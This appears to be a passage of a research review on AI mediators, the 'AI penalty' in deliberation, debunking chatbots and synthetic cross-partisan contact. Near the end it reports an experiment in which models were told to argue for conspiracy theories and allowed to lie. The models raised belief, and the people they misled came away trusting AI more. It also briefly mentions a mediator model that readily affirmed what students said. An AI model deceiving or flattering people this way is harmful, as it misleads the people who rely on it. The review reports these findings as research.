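| Li and colleagues | Participants write the whole group discussion | They knew the chatbot was an AI and the group was human | Whether the AI stayed neutral |
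| Bergen and Kraus | The AI writes to one party in private | The AI was to say what it was only if asked | Trust in the mediator |
| Hale and Gratch | The parties write their own messages and the AI adds others | They learned about it only afterwards | None reported |

Most participants in the study by Li and colleagues agreed that the chatbot stayed neutral. The published ratings do not show whether supporters and opponents of a policy agreed equally, or whether people who saw the chatbot as neutral went on to have better discussions. It was also fairly easy to believe the chatbot was neutral, because participants could not see what it had told their opponents.

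A mediator has a harder job in a shared conversation because each side can see how it treats the other. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), blind raters gave language models' messages good scores for impartiality, but the raters had no stake in the 50 invented disputes they read.

Better evidence comes from Sway, a chat platform for students who disagree about subjects such as abortion, immigration and guns. An AI facilitator called Guide joins every conversation, and the platform suggests rewordings of unconstructive messages. Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,500 students in which 87 per cent agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect and 3 per cent disagreed. So few disagreed that there cannot have been a large group on either side who thought Guide was disrespectful to one side, unless such students avoided the survey.

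Heterodox Academy promotes open inquiry in universities and helped develop Sway, so it has an interest in good results. Instructors also pick the topics and often assign the chats as coursework, so the students differ from people who choose whether to accept a mediator.

Heterodox Academy also reports that 56 per cent of students who started at one end of the opinion scale finished with a more moderate view. As in the Afghan experiment, random variation in the answers could account for some of the shift, because people at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards. The figure compares students' opinions before and after a chat, so it cannot separate Guide's influence from the influence of talking to a classmate.

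None of these studies shows that people benefited more because they thought the AI was fair. The sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment calmed down, but they had not been told that the mediator was an AI and might have reacted differently had they known. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that labelling a discussion bot as AI made no detectable difference to the number of arguments people raised, but that bot was not used to settle a dispute.

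### Disputes between strangers and between communities

The jersey seller could lose a bonus of up to $3 by walking away, and no family or neighbours would call the seller a traitor for accepting a deal. The students with imaginary roommates risked even less. People who talk about guns or Medicaid are discussing their own opinions, but they too can leave the chat and never meet their opponent again. Members of hostile communities may have lost relatives or homes in the conflict, and they often have to defend any concession to their own side.

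Less anger is probably a sign of success in a quarrel about a jersey, but in a conflict where one community has suffered much more than the other, a mediator that keeps calming people down may seem to be suppressing a legitimate grievance. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encouraged people to express emotion freely. Trading is also harder in such a conflict, because a community may refuse to give up a holy site or the return of refugees in exchange for anything, and may take offence at a mediator that proposes an exchange.

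Goodwill towards an opponent may also not extend to that opponent's leaders. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* examined how brief conversations between Americans from opposing parties affect their dislike and distrust of the other side. A friendly conversation about a perfect day made people warmer towards the other party's voters but had no effect on their feelings towards its politicians. In a conflict between communities, people often fear the other side's leaders and armed groups most.

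## How people judge a mediator they are told is an AI

The sellers who argued over a basketball jersey learned only afterwards that their mediator was an AI. Communities in conflict would expect to know beforehand, and some people might then refuse to take part. Researchers use the term "AI penalty" for the fall in ratings or willingness to take part when people are told that an AI does the job.

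### The German survey

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025, using quotas for age, gender, region and education to match the population. They wrote short descriptions of 12 tasks involved in running an online discussion:

| Part of the process | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and topics | Selecting a balanced group; finding topics |
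| Handling information | Summarising contributions; highlighting key arguments; mapping arguments and areas of agreement; combining opinions |
| Moderation | Checking facts; flagging disruptive behaviour; analysing tone and the range of views |
| Helping people take part | Adding game-like features; translating; presenting opposing perspectives |

Each respondent read six randomly chosen descriptions, three with AI doing the task and three with humans doing it. After each one, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also answered five questions about its likely quality, including whether the process would be fair, whether they trusted it, and whether people like them would struggle to be heard. The quality score therefore measures perceived legitimacy more closely than the endorsement ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments do.

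When humans did the task, 47.4 per cent were willing to take part, compared with 40.0 per cent when AI did it. The share who rated expected quality above the middle of the scale fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Average scores fell by 0.30 points for willingness and 0.29 for expected quality, which implies effect sizes (*d*) of about 0.15 and 0.22. These effects are small, but an organiser who already struggles to recruit would notice having seven fewer willing people in every hundred.

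Respondents were especially reluctant to let AI handle information and arguments, as the Habermas Machine does and as the model did for the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But they rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. One possible reason for the difference is that people can look up a fact themselves but can't easily tell what a summary has left out.

The researchers also asked people who had shown little or no interest in an AI-run session why. Of these 761 people, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted the answers into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

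The survey has two limitations. Respondents judged one-sentence descriptions and never saw an AI do any of the tasks. Each person also rated both AI and human versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference and enlarged the penalty.

Other research also suggests that people doubt AI's fairness. *Can AI Enhance People's Support for Online Moderation* reports six experiments with 6,728 people in three countries, on AI that moderates, writes or recommends online content. Participants considered humans more just than AI, although the researchers had predicted that people would view AI more favourably.

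### Who shows no penalty, and who might stay away

Attitudes to AI made a large difference to the German penalty. The fall in willingness grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how risky people thought AI was for society. It shrank by 0.07 for each extra point on a scale of AI's benefits, and by 0.10 for each extra point on a scale of anthropomorphism, which measured whether people thought AI could develop traits such as a sense of humour, consciousness or morals. Frequent use of AI reduced the penalty only slightly, and attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference.

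A person who is one standard deviation more favourable to AI than average on all three scales would slightly prefer the AI, because the adjustments add up to about 0.42 points and the average penalty is 0.30. However, some of that goodwill may depend on an exaggerated idea of what the software is, and an honest explanation of how it works could reduce it.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that AI will create a new "deliberative divide". Public discussions already attract people who are interested in politics and enjoy thinking hard, and the survey found the same pattern. If people who distrust AI also stay away, their views will be missing and the discussion will represent the public less well.

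The researchers say that this divide holds across education and social background, but their main analysis tested whether the penalty varied with attitudes to technology and AI, not with education or income. Neither education nor income predicted general willingness to take part, perhaps because agreeing to a hypothetical session requires no time or money.

In a conflict between communities, it matters whether the sceptics are mostly on one side. Suppose organisers invite 100 people from each of two communities, and 47 from each would accept a human mediator. If an AI mediator puts off 2 of these people in one community and 12 in the other, the average loss is 7 per hundred invited, as in Germany, but 45 people attend from the first community and only 35 from the second. The second community could then object that the process excluded it, even if the AI treated everyone who came fairly.

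### The same message under two labels

In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, Mirta Galesic, Joshua Becker and a collaborator tested whether people rate the same facilitator lower when they think it is an AI. They had language models write heated online arguments, such as one over whether companies or consumers should take responsibility for the environment. A facilitator's message followed each argument, and the researchers labelled the facilitator as AI or human without changing the text. Participants rated the facilitator on legitimacy, fairness, effectiveness, warmth and competence, and said how willing they would be to engage with it.

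Participants rated the mediator lower on both warmth and competence when they were told it was an AI, although the researchers had expected them to see it as cold but capable. The words were identical, so the label must have caused the difference. Similarly, Americans judged the same arms proposal differently when they thought it came from Gorbachev. People may therefore rate an AI mediator lower than a human one even when it writes equally well.

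The experiment compared ten kinds of message. Participants preferred those that acknowledged people's feelings, connected the two positions or encouraged each person to consider the other's perspective. They least liked appeals to norms, such as what other people do or what the community expects. Such appeals would probably be even riskier between hostile communities, because each may have its own norms and see the other's as part of the problem.

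People who had seen the AI facilitator were much less averse to AI facilitation than people who had not, perhaps because it was better than they had imagined. But they had only read its messages to other people, which is very different from letting an AI mediate their own dispute.

The team has so far published these results only on a project page, without the sample size, the effect sizes or separate results for legitimacy and fairness. The size of the penalty therefore cannot be compared with that in the German survey. In a second study, still under way, an AI facilitator joins live conversations between pairs of people who disagree.

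Labelling a chatbot as AI has had mixed effects in studies of live conversations. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, the bot still drew out a wider range of arguments when the researchers disclosed that it was an AI. In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a chatbot changed people's beliefs less when the researchers labelled it as AI than when they labelled it as human.

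### Reasons for and against an AI mediator in court

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) examines people's reasons in more detail. It reports a June 2025 survey of 488 Germans, who all read a story about Julia, a tenant with foul brown water in her pipes, and Alex, her landlord, who is slow to repair them. When the two go to court, staff give each of them a tablet with an AI tool that explains the legal position, asks each of them privately what terms they might accept, and drafts an agreement that gives Julia a month's free rent. This process resembles caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side separately.

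On average, respondents thought the benefits of AI mediation slightly outweighed the risks (3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5). This does not contradict the AI penalty, because nobody rated a human mediator for comparison. People can think AI mediation is worthwhile and still prefer a person. The story's happy ending may also have made the tool look good.

Respondents most often mentioned the risk that the AI would make mistakes. Their next most common concern was the lack of a human element, such as empathy or the ability to take personal circumstances into account. When the same people considered AI that only gives legal advice, they mentioned gaps in its knowledge more often than the missing human element. They seem to care more about human involvement when the AI mediates between two parties than when it advises one of them.

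Saving time was the most common benefit, followed by saving money. Some respondents hoped AI would be more neutral than a human, but this was a secondary benefit. A few expected the process to be less upsetting if they did not have to face a judge.

Respondents disagreed about whether AI would be neutral. One praised its "incorruptibility". Another believed that it took a neutral position but worried that people could feed it false information. A third had noticed that AI is easy to sway: "If you write to it that something is wrong, it often adopts this opinion." That concern has some basis, because the first AI mediator that Bergen and Kraus tested readily affirmed what students told it.

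In a survey by Kieslich and colleagues, people who considered AI fair, trustworthy and unbiased were more likely to think that the benefits of AI mediation outweighed the risks. How much they knew about AI and how often they used it made no detectable difference. The survey can't show that belief in AI's fairness causes acceptance, because both may come from a generally favourable view of AI. All the factors considered, including age, education and politics, together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

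In the survey, people who thought German courts were unfair were no more favourable to AI mediation than people who trusted them. The result might be different in a divided society, since most Germans have less reason to distrust their courts than a persecuted minority would. Still, organisers should not assume that people will trust an AI because they distrust the human alternatives.

### Why participants often rate AI highly

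The penalty seems to conflict with experiments in which participants rated AI mediation highly. Groups preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants surveyed after the sessions felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. They also cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, in which participants on a Stanford University online platform rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one on several points, including whether opposing arguments had been considered.

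These results can all be correct, because different people were answering different questions. The German survey measured expectations before any experience of AI mediation, while the experiments measured reactions afterwards, when people knew whether the AI had misrepresented them or wasted their time. Some may have been sceptical at first and changed their minds. The questions in the experiments were also often about a text or a discussion, and people can like a statement without thinking that an AI should have written it.

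Ratings after a session also leave out everyone who refused to attend. Suppose 100 people are invited to AI mediation. The 40 who accept give it an average of 5.5 out of 7, while the 60 who refuse would have given it 3. The published rating would be 5.5, although the average for all 100 would be 4. The rating can be high even if no one changed their mind about AI mediation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch make a similar point about experiments that require or pay people to take part, noting that most real discussions are voluntary.

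Expectations are better evidence than later ratings of who will come to mediation, but ratings better show how participants felt they were treated. A peace organisation needs both, because the few people willing to meet a mediator may like it even though their communities have not accepted it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest sending people real invitations and recording who accepts. A fuller experiment could randomly assign people from both communities to one of three invitations:

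| Invitation | Mediator at the session |
|---|---|
| An AI will mediate | AI |
| A person will mediate | Person |
| An AI or a person will mediate, chosen by lot | AI for half, person for half |

The difference in acceptance between the first two invitations would measure how many people decline because the mediator is an AI. People who accept the third have agreed to either kind of mediator, so a difference between the ratings of its two halves could not be due to who chose to attend, but it could still reflect either the label or the mediator's performance. To separate these, the organisers could send some groups identical messages under different labels, as in the experiment by Galesic and her colleagues. Participants would first have to agree that the organisers might withhold some details until the end.

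The organisers could measure the effect of experience by postponing the sessions of a randomly chosen group and asking everyone about AI mediation twice, before any sessions begin and again before the postponed ones. If attitudes improved only among those who had already taken part, experience would be the likely cause. Some sceptics would decline to take part, but offering a much larger payment to a random share of people might bring some of them in and show whether experience changes their minds too.

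The organisers would have to report all these results separately for each community, because an average could hide that one side came willingly while the other stayed away.

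## Chatbots that argue people out of beliefs and partisan hostility

In some experiments, psychologists have a language model argue for a position and measure how far it moves people. Such a chatbot isn't a mediator, because a mediator is supposed to leave the decision to the parties, but these experiments measure changes of mind more carefully than most studies of mediation do. Some also vary what people know about the source, which can help show whether people must accept a source as fair before it changes their minds.

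### The debunking dialogue

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), where GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, talked with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Many psychologists had argued that people cling to such theories to meet a need, such as a wish for certainty or control, so evidence would do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that believers had never heard a good answer to their own evidence, because a committed believer often knows far more about the theory than the friend who tries to argue.

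Each participant described a theory and explained what had convinced them. The model condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only participants who rated their theory 50 or higher. They randomly assigned about 60 per cent of participants to discuss their theory with the model and the rest to discuss an unrelated topic with it, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

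For the debunking conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three exchanges, which took 8.4 minutes on average, they rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in the debunking groups fell by about 20 per cent, and in the first experiment 27 per cent of the debunking group finished on the "false" side of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the comparison group. The effect sizes were very large (*d* = 1.15 and 0.79), probably in part because the experiments excluded people who doubted their theory. Excluding them narrows the spread of scores,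 so the same change in belief gives a larger effect size.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant recovery in belief. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their old belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points.

A persuasive model could also spread errors, so the researchers paid a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from a sample of the conversations. The checker rated 127 of them true and one misleading, and found no political slant in any.

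In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that no finding would change, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the fall in belief is still about 20 per cent and present after two months. The more detailed figures here come from the original version and may change slightly.

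### Why the dialogues work

People might give up a theory because the evidence is good, because they trust the machine, or because a patient and friendly conversation puts them at ease. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to separate these explanations by removing one feature of the dialogue at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
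|---|---|
| Nothing (the original procedure) | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. When the model could not use evidence, its replies still called the person's theory false, but they relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. A reply to someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks might include an appeal to think of the victims. With evidence, the replies could address the specific point that had convinced the person. For example, a reply to someone who thought the moon landing was staged could explain that a horizontal rod along the top edge of the Apollo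 flag held it out.

Friendliness seems to have contributed little. The models told to inform or to be brief made much less effort to build rapport, yet belief fell just as far. By contrast, participants in the experiment on AI facilitation by Mirta Galesic and her colleagues preferred messages that acknowledged people's feelings. A mediator may need warmth to keep the parties in the talks, even if warmth does not change what they believe.

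A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. The message had an estimated 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect. Of those assigned to the full dialogue, 5.1 per cent dropped out, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who got the single message.

The condition in which participants were warned of the AI's persuasive purpose is the most relevant to legitimacy, because nobody would call an openly persuasive source neutral. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The experiment could reliably detect only reductions of at least 6 or 7 points or so, which is more than half of the original effect. So people can change their minds without thinking that the source is neutral,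 but the warning may have moderately reduced the effect without the experiment detecting it. The warning was also mild, and telling people that a chatbot is biased against their own party would give them a stronger reason to resist.

Costello and his co-authors combined three experiments in which 2,594 participants rated their trust in tools like ChatGPT on a seven-point scale before the conversation. Each extra point of trust was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation below average still reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than the comparison group. Some participants who were not persuaded complained that the AI was untrustworthy or lacked objectivity, or that its evidence was thin.

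Having friends and family who agreed with them did not make participants much harder to persuade either. Among the quarter whose friends and relatives agreed with them most, the dialogue reduced belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. That is encouraging for work in close-knit communities, but changing an answer in a private survey is much easier than telling relatives that you have changed your mind.

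These participants signed up for paid online studies without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. Organisers of a real programme would have to say what it was for. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

### Republicans who believed in election fraud

The claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election divides communities in a way that a belief about aliens rarely does. In two experiments, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested debunking dialogues on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Both experiments took place before the 2024 election, while Donald Trump was again a candidate.

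In one condition, the model answered each participant's claims with evidence. In another, used only in the first experiment, it also tailored its arguments to values the participant had described earlier, without revealing that it had this information. In a third, the model told participants they were wrong but was instructed not to reason with them. The second experiment added a comparison group who talked about cats and dogs.

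Hopkins and colleagues measured both how likely people thought it was that fraud had changed the result and how sure they were of the specific claim they had made. The differences, in points out of 100, were small:

| Comparison | Fraud changed the result | Participant's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against bare contradiction (first experiment) | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Evidence against a chat about pets (second experiment) | −2.8 | −3.1 |
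| Bare contradiction against a chat about pets (second experiment) | −3.3 | +0.1 |

The last row is puzzling because merely contradicting people was about as effective as evidence at lowering their belief that fraud had changed the result, yet it had no effect on their confidence in their own claim. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which a contradiction could prompt as well as evidence could. People's confidence in the claim they had put into words and defended changed only when the model produced evidence, which fits the results of *Just the Facts*.

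Arguments fitted to people's values did not work significantly better or worse than evidence alone. The people who most strongly denied the election result changed their views the most. This is encouraging for efforts to reach committed partisans, but these people also had the most room to move down the scale.

The effects are much smaller than in the 2024 experiments, where participants who had chosen election fraud as their theory reduced their belief by 10.6 points more than the comparison group, with a plausible range of 5.5 to 15.7. The closest equivalent in the newer study is 3.1 points. Participants from the survey company, Lucid, tend to be less attentive, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found an 11-point effect in another Lucid sample.

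The timing is a more likely reason. Participants were asked to doubt a claim made by their own candidate in the middle of his campaign, and research on hostile media suggests that people resist most when they are strongly committed to an ongoing contest. The participants were also older (56 on average) and all Republicans, whereas the 2024 experiments recruited from the general public. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

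The election experiments also show that convincing people an election was fair may do little to improve relations between the parties. Hopkins and colleagues measured affective polarization (dislike and distrust of the other political side), and in the first experiment neither kind of argument changed it significantly.

People were also more likely to drop out of the first experiment's chat format if they were given evidence (15 per cent) than if they were only contradicted (7 per cent). Some may have found the longer messages tiring. Whatever the reason, a chatbot that changes the minds of those who stay could still lose the people an organiser most wants to reach.

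### AI and human labels

Costello, Pennycook and Rand did not hide that their debunker was an AI, and some psychologists think this helped. People might defer to a machine where they would argue with a human, because it has no political allies and nothing to gain from winning. But the German survey of AI in deliberation suggests that many people would start with a lower opinion of it.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants discuss either a conspiracy theory or another belief that lacked good evidence with a large language model. They randomly introduced the model as an AI tool or as a human expert, and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

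*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports a study of 554 participants who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 12.9 points when the researchers introduced the debunker as human and by 7.1 when they introduced it as AI. In a comparison group, it rose by 0.8. The debunker still worked when labeled as AI, but the label seems to have reduced its effect by nearly half.

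Low statistical power is a poor explanation for the conflicting results, because the experiment that found no difference was the larger one. In the COVID-19 experiment, 182 people saw the human label and 185 saw the AI label, and the results imply that individual changes had a spread of about 16 points. If the spread was the same in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, and half of the participants saw each label, that experiment had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference and was very likely to detect a 6-point one.

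The smaller experiment may have overestimated the gap, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 9.2 points. On a cruder measure, about 18 per cent of participants counted as having abandoned their belief with the human label and 12 per cent with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true gap could therefore be small enough to have gone undetected in the larger experiment.

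The subject may also matter. Boissin and colleagues let people choose from a wide range of beliefs, many with no bearing on their lives. Arguments over COVID-19 affected people's health, work and freedom of movement, and often concerned whether officials and companies had lied to them. A person who suspects powerful institutions of lying about a vaccine may also distrust a technology company's chatbot, while a human expert could seem more independent.

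Style is another possible cause. The COVID-19 researchers wrote instructions for a second model to rewrite messages as though a human expert had typed them in a hurry, with a few mistakes and no compliments. If only people who saw the human label received rewritten messages, the style may have contributed to the gap. However, Boissin and colleagues used a similar rewriting step and found that tone made no significant difference.

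The COVID-19 experiment also offers some of the most direct evidence that judging a source fair can affect how much people change their beliefs. Participants rated the debunker as more neutral when they thought it was human than when they thought it was an AI, and those who saw more neutrality ended up believing their theory less. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the 6.1-point difference in belief between the human and AI labels. Participants felt more pressure on their freedom to decide when they thought the debunker was an AI, but this did not reliably explain the difference in belief.

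That analysis can't prove that perceived neutrality caused the change. The researchers assigned the label at random, but participants formed their own impressions of neutrality, and people who have just been persuaded may call a source neutral because they now agree with it. Researchers could settle the question by giving everyone the same arguments from the same kind of source and varying only the reasons for thinking it neutral, such as who approved its instructions.

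An organiser could not honestly label a chatbot as human. If the AI label reduces the effect, a peacebuilding group would have to make up the difference another way, perhaps by having a trusted person introduce the chatbot, as ALLMEP's staff vouched for the software that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used.

### From false beliefs to feelings about a group

Correcting a belief should improve relations between groups more when the belief is an accusation against one of them. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued against it. Belief fell substantially relative to two control conditions, and participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably.

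These people were not asked to like anyone, so correcting the accusation seems to have removed some of the reason for their dislike. In the election experiments, by contrast, fraud was only one accusation against the Democrats, and a Republican who stops believing it may have many other reasons to dislike them.

Talking people out of a belief can create new conflict. In the second of the 2024 experiments, people who had been talked out of a theory became more willing to ignore or argue against those who still believed it. Researchers who want less misinformation would count that as a success. But if the theory is common in one community, people who abandon it may fall out with their neighbours, and neighbours who feel betrayed are unlikely to accept another chatbot.

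### A bot that stands in for the other party

A chatbot can also target hostility directly by playing a member of a group the user dislikes. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) call this "synthetic contact" in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. In five experiments with 3,960 participants in total, they had Americans talk to an OpenAI model instructed to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican, whichever was the opposing party.

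They first tested whether people would agree to such a conversation. 608 participants chose repeatedly between three minutes of text chat about immigration with a supporter of the other party and a period of thinking about their own death. The software changed the length of that period after each choice until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. Participants had to carry out their final choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Three minutes with a human opponent seemed as bad as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent.

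This need not contradict the AI penalty in the German survey, because the German respondents were comparing AI with human organisers who had no declared side, while the Americans were comparing it with a political opponent. People who would rather have a human mediator may still prefer to meet the other side through a machine first. The Americans didn't welcome the AI either, since the typical participant would have spent some minutes thinking about death to avoid it.

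In the next experiment, 500 participants guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, both before and after a ten-minute chat. Before the chat, Democrats thought Republicans opposed such products, when the average Republican mildly favoured them. Republicans guessed more accurately about Democrats. After the chat, guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, mostly because Democrats improved. Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100.

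The Republican bot was itself inaccurate. It scored 3.08 on the same questions, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic bot erred in the opposite direction, scoring 4.58 against 4.15. Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that a guide doesn't have to be perfect, just less wrong than the learner. Democrats learned something from the Republican bot only because their own idea of Republicans had been even less accurate.

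That is a reasonable standard for teaching, but not for representation. A Republican who read those conversations could fairly object that a machine had made the party look less concerned about the environment than it is, and that nobody had asked Republicans to approve the description. Between peoples at war, a bot presented as speaking for a community would probably cause much greater offence, and its errors could do harm. Designers could reduce the problem by matching the bot's answers to survey data, as Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest, and by letting members of the community correct it.

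The experiment on learning had no comparison group, so the researchers ran another with 679 Democrats, who either talked to the Republican bot, debated cats and dogs with a different bot, or played Space Invaders. Afterwards the first group rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, which is still cold, and the other two groups rated them at 17 (*d* of nearly 0.6). Talking to an AI is therefore not enough by itself to make people warmer.

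The true difference may be smaller than the one measured. The researchers recruited 753 people and excluded those who, among other things, kept switching to other browser tabs. This left 198 people in the group with the Republican bot, and 244 and 237 in the others. If the groups began at equal size, about a fifth of those assigned to the Republican bot were excluded, and no more than 6 per cent of the others. Democrats who most disliked the conversation may have been the most likely to click away, which would make the bot look more effective than it was.

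A later experiment with 1,104 Democrats measured warmth both before and after a five-minute chat and found a similar immediate effect of 9.8 points. A week later the difference was 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant. Combining this follow-up with one from the previous experiment showed a small lasting effect (*d* = 0.12), which came mainly from the more extreme half of participants. Debunked conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, had not recovered after two months. This may be because people hear new reasons to dislike the other party every day but seldom hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory.

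Even a brief change could be useful if an organiser acts on it at once. In the remaining experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes either discussing immigration with the bot for the other party or talking to the one that debated pets. The researchers then offered them a choice between a conversation with a human opponent and three minutes of thinking about death. After the pet debate, 61 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 67 per cent after the immigration discussion. The rise was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, although the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

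The gain was modest, at six more acceptances in every hundred, but it was in willingness to take part, which most of these studies don't measure. A mediator could offer each side a private conversation with a bot and invite them to a joint meeting straight afterwards. The Americans in the experiment faced only three minutes of typing, and their alternative was deliberately unpleasant, so the gain might be smaller when people can stay at home.

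### How synthetic contact changes feelings

Contact between people seems to reduce prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, but Lira Luttges and colleagues think their bots worked mainly by giving information. They had a model score 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 on how much the bot contradicted stereotypes of its party. The party bots averaged 2.8, compared with 1.3 for the pet bots. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. In the experiment with Space Invaders, the pet bot was rated more empathetic than the party bot, but it did not change people's feelings about Republicans.

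The participants who corrected their picture of the other party most also warmed to it most. However, the researchers did not vary how much information the bots gave, whereas *Just the Facts* did so for debunking. The pet bots also had instructions to avoid politics, so they had little chance of scoring well on contradicting political stereotypes.

In the earlier experiment on cross-party conversations, a chat about a perfect day made people warmer, but a debate about their disagreements did not. Synthetic contact had its effect even though the conversations were about policy. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can take in an opponent's views more easily when no opponent is there to judge them. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed. The researchers told participants to find out how the other party thinks, and in some cases to imagine themselves as impartial policy researchers.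 People might also become warmer towards a human opponent if they were asked to interview that person rather than defeat them.

### Who chooses the direction

In caucus mediation, a party's objection can change the next draft. With a debunking bot, researchers decide before the conversation which belief the bot should argue against, and it answers even a good objection without changing that goal. The conversation can change only the participant's views, and the other party need not even know it took place.

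That arrangement is easy to defend when the evidence is overwhelming. A fair mediator should not propose a compromise between someone who thinks the moon landing was faked and someone who doesn't. But in a long conflict, each side holds some false beliefs, and the sides usually disagree about which beliefs are false. A chatbot that corrected only Palestinian errors, or only Israeli ones, would serve one side even if every correction was true. The Israeli and Palestinian facilitators agreed together on what could be said about 7 October, which suggests an alternative. Both communities could agree on which claims to examine and what evidence would count, and then both talk to the chatbot.

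People cannot be relied on to notice when a chatbot is persuading them of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the models to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others, and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. The researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against a theory, although doing so produced more of the very large changes in belief.

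Some safeguards worked. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them, and a later correction reversed the damage. But each of these safeguards depends on the developer or the organisation that writes the model's instructions. Participants' own judgment did not protect them. Those whom the model had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the other participants did, and came away with more trust in AI.

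## Warnings that a chatbot is biased against one's party

Participants in the COVID-19 experiment who thought the debunker was neutral gave up more of their conspiracy theory, but they may have called it neutral because it had already persuaded them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) avoided this problem by warning randomly chosen Americans, before the conversation began, that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. Everyone then talked to the same version of ChatGPT with the same instructions.

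### Six beliefs about the economy

The two political scientists ran their survey between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with quotas for party, age and sex to approximate the US population. They showed people six pairs of statements and asked which statement in each pair was closer to their view. One was always a common belief that most academic economists reject:

| Common belief | Economists' view |
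|---|---|
| The government should cut spending when money is short, as a household must | Deficits are a tool for managing the economy |
| Rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing | Rent control harms both |
| An immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen | Immigration expands the economy and can create jobs |
| Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave | Trade deficits can mean cheaper goods and more investment |
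| Tax cuts pay for themselves | The extra growth is usually too small to replace the lost revenue |
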